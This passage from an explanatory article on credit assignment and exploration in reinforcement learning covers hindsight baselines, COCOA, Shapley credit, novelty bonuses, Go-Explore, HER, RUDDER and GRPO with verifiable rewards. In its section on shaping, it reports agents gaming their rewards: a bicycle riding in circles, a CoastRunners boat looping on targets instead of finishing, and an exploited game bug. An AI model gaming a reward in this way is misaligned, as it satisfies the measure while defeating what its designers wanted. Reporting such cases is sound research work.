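A lucky trip down returns more than an unlucky trip up, but the skill column still ranks the two actions correctly. Skill here is measured relative to the agent's own average behavior, so an expert that always makes the same excellent move has a skill term of zero.

The method learns all three terms by fitting them to the returns observed in episodes, subject to two constraints. The skill terms must average to zero over the policy's actions, and the luck terms must average to zero over nature's moves. The first constraint is easy to impose because the policy gives the probability of each action. The second requires the probabilities of nature's moves, so the method also trains a network to model how states follow one another.

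A four-state example shows why separating skill from luck can reduce the data needed. Two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Over 1,000 simulated repetitions, fitting advantages gave accurate values for the starting states sooner than averaging returns or temporal-difference learning did. The method uses the policy's known probability of one half for each action, so it doesn't have to estimate that from samples. The environment adds no randomness after the start, so this example tests only how well the method handles the agent's own randomness.

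### Baselines that use hindsight

An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew when it acted. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, CCA, that also uses what happened afterwards. In its example, Alice plays soccer with strangers and makes several mistakes, but her teammate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, plain REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. A baseline based on what she knew beforehand doesn't help much, because she had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning. A baseline that accounts for Megan's ability is close to +1, so subtracting it leaves Alice with almost no credit for the win.

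CCA learns such a baseline in four steps:

1. After an episode, a hindsight network reads the whole record and writes a short numerical summary, Φ, for each step.
2. A value network predicts the return from the state and Φ. This prediction is the baseline.
3. A third network tries to guess the agent's action from the state and Φ. If its guesses differ from the policy's own probabilities, Φ contains information about the action, and training penalises the hindsight network.
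4. The policy update uses the return minus the baseline.

The third step is necessary because the proof that a baseline drops out of the average update relies on the policy's own action probabilities. Those probabilities stay the same for every value of Φ only if Φ contains no information about the action; otherwise the proof fails.

At the fork, suppose Φ reveals only that the coin added 1. The baseline is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which leaves +0.5 for going up and −0.5 for going down. These are the two actions' advantages. The variance of the return minus the baseline falls from 1.25 to 0.25. Now suppose Φ also reveals the action. The baseline becomes 2 after going up and 1 after going down. These equal the returns, so the agent learns nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes every outcome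 to chance.

In the first experiment, the agent saw a whole number between −10 and 10 and had to choose the same number. Its reward was minus the squared error plus random noise, and it also received a list of feedback numbers that mixed the target, its action and the noise. As the noise grew, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. But CCA's performance dropped when there was very little noise. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so it attributed part of the reward to chance when hardly any of it was due to chance. Weakening the penalty in the third step made performance much worse.

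### A key, ten apples and a door

A harder task, Key-to-Door, has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, which earns no reward, and collect ten apples in the second. In the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In one version every apple is worth 1, and in the other the apples in an episode all have the same value, chosen at random to be 1 or 10.

An agent that always collects every apple but never takes the key earns 10 or 100 in the second version, so its ordinary baseline is 55. The table shows the credit for picking up the key if this agent does take it and opens the door.

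| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline, with key | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary baseline, without key | +45 | −45 |
| Hindsight baseline, with key | +1 | +1 |
| Hindsight baseline, without key | 0 | 0 |

The key adds 1 point to the return regardless of the apples' value, but the apples add variation with a standard deviation of 45 points. Even an agent that took the key in half its episodes, and always opened the door when it had the key, would need about 32,000 episodes for the key's effect on complete returns to reach two standard errors.

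The researchers trained each method ten times. With random apple values, an actor-critic agent (a policy-gradient learner with an ordinary learned baseline) needed around three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while CCA quickly and consistently learned to open it. When every apple was worth 1, both solved the task perfectly. Since the versions differ only in the apples, this is good evidence that variance from the apples held the actor-critic agent back. CCA's trained network also worked as intended. In one version, its summary drew mostly on the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and hardly at all on the door.

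In a third task, an agent worked on up to six puzzles at once. It chose between coloured boxes in one room and learned the result much later in another, after visiting rooms from other puzzles. Much of the noise came from the agent's own choices in those other puzzles. Correct answers earned 80 or 100 points in two puzzles and between 2 and 10 in the others. CCA solved all six within 500 million steps. After two billion steps, the actor-critic agent reliably solved only the two with large rewards.

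In all these tasks, there is evidence of luck that doesn't depend on the action under study, such as the value of an apple. If a coin toss changed only the final score, the hindsight network could infer the result of the toss only from the return, which also depends on the action.

*Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates luck from the return itself, as its rank among the returns that the same action could have produced. The baseline is the average, over all actions, of the return at that rank. At the fork, a return of 2 is in the upper half of the outcomes for going up. The upper-half outcome for going down is 1, so the baseline is 1.5 and the advantage is again +0.5. Subtracting this baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the estimated return distributions are exact, whereas an ordinary baseline can be wrong without biasing the update. A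 variant also uses later observations to estimate luck. For example, a driver who has seen the weather can tell that traffic would have been slow on every route home.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

Another approach gives each reward separately to the actions that made it more likely. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, ask whether the agent would still have reached a reward if it had acted differently. Their method, COCOA, compares two probabilities:

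w = P(reward | state, action) / P(reward | state) − 1

If a reward can occur more than once, expected counts replace the probabilities. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and always opens the door when it can. The probability of the door reward is 1 with the key, 0 without it and 0.5 overall, so w is +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. An apple is equally likely either way, so w is 0 for both actions and the apple's reward doesn't affect the choice about the key.

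By Bayes' rule, w also equals the probability that the agent took the action, given that the reward occurred, divided by the policy's probability for that action, minus 1. A network can therefore learn w by predicting the earlier action from the reward. COCOA uses such predictions to measure credit, whereas CCA trains its summary to be of no help in predicting the action. The word "counterfactual" also means different things in the two methods. COCOA compares probabilities across all the ways an episode might go, while CCA tries to hold the luck of a single episode fixed.

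Hindsight credit assignment (HCA), the earlier method that COCOA builds on, guesses the action from a later *state*. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this assigns credit for the wrong thing. While the agent collects apples, its state includes whether it is carrying the key. This is enough to tell for certain what the agent did in the first room, so w is +1 for the action it took, and every apple counts towards that action. They prove that HCA reduces to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Detailed states therefore make HCA's measure of credit worse, even though they help an agent choose actions.

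They tested the argument on a one-dimensional version of Key-to-Door with 100 steps between key and door. The task was small enough to calculate the true gradient and to give each method perfect values or probabilities. With these perfect inputs, COCOA learned almost immediately, as fast as a method that used the exact value of every action, while HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. When neural networks had to learn the inputs, COCOA was still the most efficient, but the method that used action values fell behind because those values combine the rewards from the apples and the door. As the distance between key and door grew, gradient estimates became noisier for every method except COCOA, whose estimates hardly changed.

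COCOA did noticeably worse in a variation where the door's reward had the same value as one kind of apple, because it could not distinguish the two by value alone. A version that learned features of the rewarding object instead of using its value didn't have this problem.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out a flaw in COCOA that the one-dimensional task did not reveal. COCOA applies its question only to later rewards. Like REINFORCE, it credits the reward that arrives immediately after an action to that action, whatever the cause. This does little harm in Key-to-Door, because no noisy reward comes immediately after the choice about the key.

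The test is a 50-step task about carrying an umbrella. Only the first action matters. The final reward is +0.02 if that action suited the weather and −0.02 if it didn't. Every earlier step gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. COCOA strengthens the first action whenever the first reward is +0.12 and weakens it otherwise. It makes the same mistake at later steps, where the actions have no effect.

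The remedy is to apply COCOA's weight w to the immediate reward as well. Since a reward of +0.12 is equally likely after either action, its w is 0 and it no longer affects the update. Over ten runs each, COCOA learned much more slowly than the corrected version. Both versions received perfect hindsight probabilities, so the error was in the formula and not in the training of a network. In a separate two-action test with normally distributed rewards, the correction cut the variance of the gradient estimate from 5.99 to 0.11 when the actions were equally likely, and from 2.17 to 0.01 when one had a probability of 90%.

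Ramesh and colleagues prove that with perfect hindsight, the correction never increases variance in single-choice tasks or in tasks where only the final step earns a reward. In other tasks, it can increase variance because the immediate reward sometimes offsets noise in later rewards. They also find that ordinary actor-critic methods are preferable when useful feedback closely follows the action.

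### A branch of skill and a branch of luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that even these methods don't fully separate skill from luck, because they assess each action on its own and leave out how later actions combine with it. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, and treat the agent's actions as the players. A simulator replays an episode, resamples some of the actions from the policy, and measures how the return changes.

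The main test, SkillLuck, lasts 100 steps. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start gives a reward of about 1 or 0, and no later action affects the outcome.

Suppose a beginner with even odds takes the skill branch and wins. Without discounting or added noise, resampling only the first action lowers the expected return from 1 to 0.75. Resampling only the last action, or both actions, lowers it to 0.5. If the simulator resamples the first action and then the last, each accounts for a drop of 0.25. In the opposite order, the last action accounts for the whole drop of 0.5. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. On the luck branch, the first action gets +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which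 averages to zero, and the last action always gets 0.

The task is hard because both branches are worth 0.5 to an untrained agent, so neither first action is better until the agent has learned which last action to take. Li and colleagues also add noise with standard deviation σ to every reward, and they allow 3,000 episodes. At σ = 3, an agent that has already learned the last action but uses complete returns would need roughly 60,000 episodes for the gap between the branches to reach two standard errors.

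Li and colleagues added their credits to PPO and compared the result with plain PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier methods, including CCA, COCOA and quantile credit assignment. They ran each condition 50 times. They predicted that methods unable to carry credit across 100 steps would default to the luck branch, and that HCA would fail because both branches end in the same observation.

- Without noise, HCA failed, but several other methods did as well as the Shapley method or better.
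- With σ = 3, the Shapley method did best and all the others got worse. REINFORCE and PPO both failed.

A run counted as a success if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time wherever its choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. A failed agent might therefore have settled on an action that was rewarded by luck, or it might have stayed undecided, so the failures of REINFORCE and PPO are consistent with the prediction but don't prove it.

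The reversal between the two conditions suggests that the method helps here mainly by reducing noise. Where a replay matches the original episode, it reuses the recorded outcomes, so their noise cancels when the simulator compares the two returns. Without noise, the method loses this benefit, and its own sampling adds a little error because it made only one replay per episode.

In another of their tasks, only the first of 100 noisy steps affects the final reward. With σ = 10, the Shapley method succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. REINFORCE could have succeeded about half the time without learning anything, because there were only two options and Li and colleagues describe its policy as drifting at random until it settled.

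Another test used a lock that offered a tempting smaller reward for giving up at every stage. Every run began with one recorded success, so the agent didn't have to find the code, only learn from that success. All the earlier methods failed by 15 stages. The Shapley method still worked on longer locks, though less well as they grew, and only when it more often replayed episodes that contained influential actions. It needed fewer episodes than the others, but it ran 16 replays for each one, so it didn't save simulated steps overall.

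The method also needs a simulator that can replay an episode with different actions, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have. Its credits depend on what the agent would otherwise have done. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, all 13 steps of the best route got similar credit when the alternative was random movement. The steps after the door got almost none when the alternative was an agent that always headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

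### Teams that share a reward

When everyone in a team learns from one shared reward, each agent's choices add noise to the reward the others learn from, so Megan's play was a matter of luck for Alice.

Suppose ten agents act independently, and each is equally likely to add 1 or 0 to the team's reward. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so each agent contributes 0.25 to a total variance of 2.5. A tenth of the variance comes from an agent's own action, and the rest comes from its teammates. Its average update is as large as if it were working alone, but it needs about 36 trials before the estimated effect of its action is twice the standard error. In a team of 100, it needs about 400.

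An agent's share of the reward variance changes as the team learns. If nine of the ten agents learn to make the right choice 99% of the time, their combined variance falls to about 0.09, and a tenth agent still choosing at random causes nearly three quarters of the team's variance. The share also depends on how the agents' contributions combine. If the team earns 1 only when all ten agents choose correctly, and all ten still choose at random, each agent causes about 0.1% of the variance instead of 10%.

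David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy around 2000, now known as the difference reward. Each agent receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned if that agent had taken some fixed default action and everyone else had acted as they did:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

If an agent adds 1 and its teammates add 4, the team earns 5. If the agent had taken a default action that adds nothing, the team would have earned 4, so the agent's reward, D, is 5 − 4 = 1. The teammates' contributions cancel, so all the variance in the agent's reward comes from its own action. The subtracted 4 is a baseline that doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in its action that raises D raises the team's reward by the same amount.

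Calculating an agent's difference reward requires knowing what the team would have earned if that agent had made the default choice. Difference rewards also don't solve the problem of sparse rewards. If all ten agents have to be right and the default is the wrong choice, an agent's difference reward is still zero unless its nine teammates all choose correctly, which untrained agents do on average once in 512 attempts.

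Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (Foerster et al., 2018) replace the calculation with a learned estimate. During training, a central network estimates the team's return from everyone's actions. Each agent's baseline is the average of these estimates over the actions it could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. In the same example, the estimate is 5 if the agent adds 1 and 4 if it adds 0. If the agent is equally likely to do either, the baseline is 4.5 and the advantage of adding 1 is +0.5. The agents don't need the central network after training, but errors in its estimates can still distort their learning.

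Both remedies require information about what the teammates did. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an agent can learn to extract this information from its own feedback. In a team version of the number-matching task, each agent had its own target and received the sum of the whole team's rewards. The researchers added no noise to the rewards, so the noise in each agent's return came from its teammates' targets and choices. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient did worse as the team grew. CCA agents learned faster and performed better, but never reached the optimal policy.

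## Experiments on games and robot tasks with sparse rewards

Unlike those small simulations, video games and robot tasks don't include a list of the actions that matter, and in the hardest ones an untrained agent never earns a reward. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game for the Atari 2600 console.

### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The player controls an explorer called Panama Joe, who starts near the top of an underground room. He earns no points until he picks up a key on the far side, which is worth 100. To reach it, he has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, walk back while jumping over a rolling skull, and climb a third ladder. He loses a life if he falls too far or touches the skull.

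Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. With 18 joystick actions available at each decision, there are about 10⁸⁸ sequences of that length. Many of them reach the key, so a random player's chance is far better than 1 in 10⁸⁸, but it is still very poor. To finish the first level, a player has to collect three of its four keys and visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms.

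DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), the 2015 Atari agent that clipped its rewards, explored with the ε-greedy rule. It played many games about as well as a human tester but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Two stronger successors, Rainbow and IQN, also have a median score of 0 on that game after 200 million frames in Lintunen and Machado's comparison. As with the combination lock, a better update rule doesn't help until the agent finds a reward.

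### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to give the agent a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which computes this bonus using two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and it turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is small for familiar screens and large for screens unlike any in the training data.

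Suppose one action leads to a corridor the agent has seen thousands of times and another leads to a ladder it has reached twice. Both earn 0 points, so the game's rewards give no reason to prefer either. The bonus makes the ladder more valuable, but this difference disappears as the agent reaches the ladder more often.

Earlier bonuses of this kind often rewarded errors in predicting the next screen. An agent with such a bonus can get stuck watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. RND avoids this in principle, since the first network always gives the same output for the same screen. But Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that, in practice, RND can still treat random images as new for a long time.

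Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, without the game's points. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in the first level, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a game return of 6,700 at some point. This worked because keys open doors to new rooms, so an agent looking for novelty also collects points. The bonus alone would work less well in a game where seeking novelty doesn't lead to progress.

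With rewards for both novelty and points, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. It kept a separate value estimate for each kind of reward. The novelty estimate included rewards from later games, because a player who dies while trying a risky jump can still explore in the next game. The points estimate stopped at the end of each game, since otherwise the agent might collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

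RND's average score was 8,152, compared with a human reference score of 4,753. Later methods based on novelty bonuses scored higher. Mhammedi and Cohan list 9,429 for MEME (2022) and about 14,500 for BYOL-Hindsight (2023). *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a bonus based on learning progress instead of raw prediction error. With this bonus, the agent reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

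### Returning to the frontier

A novelty bonus fades once the agent has collected it, so the agent can lose interest in an area before it has searched what lies beyond. Random exploratory moves can also kill it on the way back. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore (2019) to avoid both problems. It works in a loop:

1. Group similar situations into "cells", and keep a saved game for each cell reached so far.
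2. Pick a promising cell and load its saved game.
3. Play random actions from there, and save any new cells.

After the search, Go-Explore's second phase trains a policy on the best routes. In the simpler version, a cell is a shrunken, low-detail copy of the screen. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes a version with domain knowledge that defines a cell by the level, the room, the keys held and Joe's approximate position. The simpler version averaged 43,791 points, and the designers reported more than 650,000 with domain knowledge.

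The search doesn't require policy updates, so it can make progress while every return is 0. On the 20-stage combination lock, an agent that always reloads the furthest stage it has reached needs about two tries per stage, or about 40 in total, instead of about a million episodes.

Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU, also uses saved games but not cells. Groups of simulated players explore in parallel, each mostly repeating one random action for a short stretch. When a player dies, the program replaces it with a copy of the surviving player that has the most points. Ties are common when rewards are sparse, and the program breaks them in favour of the player in the least familiar state, as measured by RND's prediction error. Exploration failed without this novelty measure. If all the players in a group die, the group goes back to earlier saved states.

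These searches used at most 400 million frames each and produced routes worth an average of 98,249 points. The second phase trained a policy with PPO, first from saved states near the end of a route, where success is more likely, and then from progressively earlier ones. The trained policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best run averaged 263,111. This appears to be the highest published score without domain knowledge, although the search relied on a few hand-written rules about what counts as dying. One of these rules stopped the players from exploiting a previously unknown bug in the game.

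The same approach solved four simulated robot tasks from camera images: hammering a nail, opening a door, moving a ball to a target and walking a four-legged robot through a maze. Success rates were between 95% and 100%. In the three hand tasks, the search phase gave an extra reward for first touching the hammer, door handle or ball, and ended the attempt if the hand lost contact. The results on those tasks therefore don't show what search can do with the final reward alone.

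Reloading a saved game is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a physical robot. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, doesn't reload saved games and learns from a single copy of the game. It learns ten *options*, skills that last several steps, such as moving right and down ladders. It finds them without using the game's points, by learning which features of the screen change slowly as it moves around and then rewarding each skill for increasing or decreasing one of those features. A handful of options can take Joe to the first key, so the agent has far fewer decisions to get right by chance.

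| Method | Average score | How it finds reward | Reloads saved games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | random actions | no |
| RND | 8,152 | novelty bonus | no |
| Go-Explore, no domain knowledge | 43,791 | random play from saved cells | yes |
| GowU | 196,312 | copies of the leading player | yes |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | learned skills | no |

The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods, because most of Burda and colleagues' runs used about 2 billion frames from 128 copies of the game, ten times as many frames as Wayfarer had.

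### Relabelling failures

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced hindsight experience replay (HER) in 2017. The method produces differences in reward from failed attempts. It applies to tasks where the goal can vary and the agent receives the goal as part of its input.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests its method, HER, on a task where the agent sees a string of n bits and a target string, and flips one bit per step. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with target 1011, and flips the second bit and then the fourth. It ends at 0101, and both steps earn −1. HER stores this attempt, along with a copy in which the target was 0101. In the copy, the last flip earns 0, while flipping any other bit would have earned −1. A Q-learner can learn from the copy because its updates don't require the agent to have been pursuing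 that target when it acted.

From the copy, the agent learns to reach 0101, not the real target, 1011. This helps with 1011 only because one network handles all targets, and what it learns about one carries over to others. It carried over well in this test, where plain DQN solved the task only up to about 13 bits, while DQN with HER solved it up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ possible strings.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a block, slide a puck and pick up a block. The reward was 0 when the object was close to its target and −1 otherwise. A standard algorithm for continuous actions failed at all three tasks, and adding a novelty bonus helped somewhat with sliding only. With HER, the same algorithm learned all three.

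"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) also tested shaped rewards, based on the object's distance to the target, in place of the sparse reward. With these rewards, the arm failed at every task, with or without HER. One explanation in the paper is that a clumsy first push usually moves the block the wrong way and earns a penalty, so the arm may learn not to touch it.

HER can't create differences in reward from every failed attempt. If the arm never touches the block, the relabelled goal is where the block already was, so every action counts as a success. Relabelling can also give an action credit for luck. If a coin toss decides where a puck ends up, the relabelled goal always matches the result, so the relabelled copies make the action look more reliable than it was.

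### Moving delayed rewards forward

In some tasks, the reward comes long after the action that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves each reward to the step at which it becomes predictable. The method trains a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the episode so far, to predict the episode's total return at every step. It then replaces the original rewards with the changes in this prediction from one step to the next.

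Suppose an agent picks up a key in half of its episodes and later earns 1 at a door whenever it has the key. Before the agent chooses, the best prediction of its total reward is 0.5. Taking the key raises the prediction to 1 and leaving it lowers the prediction to 0, so the agent immediately receives the change, +0.5 or −0.5, as its reward. Opening the door earns nothing because the prediction was already 1. If a coin toss then changes the score, that change is credited to the step when the coin lands, so an agent that counts only the next reward never confuses it with the effect of the key.

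Each episode's total reward stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change. In this example, the new rewards match those from potential-based shaping with the true value of each state as the potential. But here the network learns its predictions from finished episodes, so a programmer doesn't have to supply them.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks with adjustable delays, with 100 trials for each delay. In one, the agent could run from a bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or try to defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. In another, only the first two of 20 moves mattered, and the right moves lost the agent 50 points before earning it 150 at the end. In every task, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than the alternatives. On the bomb task, its lead over a form of Q-learning that passes rewards back several steps at a time grew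 exponentially with the delay.

They also added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games and highlighted four where rewards arrive between 122 and 272 frames after the first relevant action. Adding RUDDER raised the average score from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the four games suit the method.

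RUDDER can't find a first reward. If every episode returns 0, the correct prediction is always 0 and there is nothing to move.

### Learned shaping before and after the first success

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, calculated how much difference the first reward makes. Their method, ExploRS, adds a novelty bonus and a learned reward to the task's reward. The novelty bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. The learned reward increases for actions that have led to better task returns than the policy's average.

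They analysed a simplified learner on a chain of states. The only reward is at the right-hand end, n₁ steps from the start, and the n₂ states to the left of the start are useless. The table applies their formulas with n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| Added to the task reward | Steps to learn the best policy | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
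| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Novelty bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The learned reward has the same lower bound as no shaping, because it can't learn anything until the agent reaches the goal. Once the novelty bonus has led the agent there, the learned reward cuts the remaining work by a factor of 20. Like the learned reward, RUDDER needs returns that already differ. RND and the count-based bonus create differences in reward when the task provides none, and HER does too if failed attempts end in different places. Go-Explore and GowU search without using reward differences until they find some.

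In simulations of this chain, ExploRS beat each of its two parts used alone, with both REINFORCE and Q-learning. When Devidze and colleagues added a distraction worth 0.01 points on the left, methods that learned their shaping only from task rewards could fail or end up with a worse policy. In another task, where the agent had to pick the right key out of ten, these methods did worse than no shaping when there were distractions.

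ExploRS did less well when another team tested it on larger tasks. In *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 0 on a robot pushing task and about 5 on a task where a four-legged robot has to stand up. Their method, SASR, scored 167 and 95, respectively. On Montezuma's Revenge, ExploRS scored 3,972 and SASR scored 6,738.

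SASR rewards each state according to how often past visits to it, or to similar states, belonged to successful episodes. It draws the reward at random from a Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain this success rate still is. The draw averages 0.5 for an unvisited state and 0.1 after eight visits that all ended in failure. So before the first success, SASR works as a novelty bonus, much like the high starting values that let a Q-learner solve the lock. After some successes, the same formula favours states that tend to lead to the goal. Learning suffered when Ma and colleagues replaced the random draw with the success rate itself.

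SASR had the highest score on most of the 14 tasks tested, but not on Montezuma's Revenge, where a newer version of RND scored 6,829. SASR's bonus isn't a difference in potential, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover it, and an agent could in principle collect extra reward by staying in a promising state.

### Subgoals that earn nothing

These methods get their extra reward from different sources, and its timing also matters. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studied tasks in which the agent must complete a step that earns no reward, like the rope in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

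They first questioned the usual measure of sparsity, the share of possible moves that earn a reward. In a small maze, 3 of 101 moves led to the goal. Disabling up to four unrewarded moves raised this share from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but a random explorer then reached the goal less often. The measure fails here because it counts moves on the map. Counting how often the untrained agent earns a reward would have ranked the mazes correctly.

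The main task is a grid that several agents must cross together. Each agent can block laser beams of its own colour so that the others can pass, but touching a beam of another colour is fatal. The agents earn points for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but not for getting past a laser. MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to discover subgoals, did no better than VDN, a standard method for teams. Both completed the task easily once crossing a laser earned a reward. MASER picks its subgoals by expected return, which may be why it overlooks a step that hasn't yet led to a reward.

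On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based bonus for each agent's first crossing of each laser, and delayed it by zero to four steps. Over 30 runs per setting, VDN learned better policies the sooner the bonus arrived, even though the number of rewards stayed the same. VDN learns values, which pass rewards back to earlier steps gradually, so even a short delay can slow learning.

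### Shaping that taught the wrong behaviour

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a distant goal. Their first version rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the start. It earned a reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so it could collect reward indefinitely. A potential-based bonus would have prevented this.

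In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an OpenAI experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. The game's designers had supplied the shaping by awarding points for targets. Those points guide human players along the course because the players also want to win, but the agent was rewarded only for points.

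Both agents received plenty of reward differences and learned from them correctly. The differences just favoured the wrong actions.

### What a game score leaves out

A method that works on one hard game often fails on another. The table gives median scores from Lintunen and Machado's comparison, which also includes DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside that model.

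| Game | Random play | Human | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

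DreamerV3 scored three times as much as Wayfarer in Solaris and nothing in Venture. In Skiing, both did far worse than random play. Skiing tests credit assignment more than exploration, because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. In Pitfall!, none of the learning agents had a positive score, although Wayfarer had learned skills for crossing pits and water by 20% of the way through training. GowU averaged 101,972 there, using saved games and with the game's timer switched off during the search.

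Scores for the same method also vary between studies. RND's average on Montezuma's Revenge is 8,152 in Mhammedi and Cohan's table and 5,494 in Ma and colleagues'. In the tests for *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, a reimplementation of NGU, another exploration method, earned no reward in 50 million steps. NGU's designers had reported an average of 8,400 on Pitfall!, but with far more training. Such gaps can reflect the training budget, settings or code quality as much as the idea being tested.

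Removing one part of a method at a time helps separate the effects of exploration and credit assignment, which a score alone does not. Without options, Wayfarer had a median score across ten games, measured relative to human play, of about 40% of the full version's. When it used options only to explore and didn't learn their values, it remained competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Most of the benefit in those games seems to come from reaching rewards at all, while in other games the agent also seems to gain from learning which options lead to rewards.

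## Training runs in which every attempt earns the same reward

Developers train many language models on tasks with checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Two attempts at the same prompt therefore earn either the same reward or rewards that differ by a full point.

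### How often eight rewards agree

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and GRPO samples eight answers. All eight are right with probability p⁸ and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance that every answer earns the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Equal rewards in a group of 8 | Equal rewards in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0% |
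| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99% | 94% |

Researchers call a set of rollouts with equal rewards a *zero-variance group*. Every answer in it has a GRPO advantage of zero.

Even when the advantages are all zero, the model can still change, because many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Only this penalty is left, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, on 190 problems from the MATH set, each of which it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

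They also trained the model on one problem at a time, including ten that it had failed in all eight attempts. In three of those ten runs, the reward stayed at zero throughout, and the model then scored between 62.8% and 64.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, compared with 64.0% before training. In the other seven, the model found the right answer, and its average reward on the training problem rose to at least 0.98. Its MATH-500 scores after those runs ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%. The model therefore changed substantially only in runs where its attempts earned different rewards, and the change sometimes lowered its test score.

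### Why one success gets a large push

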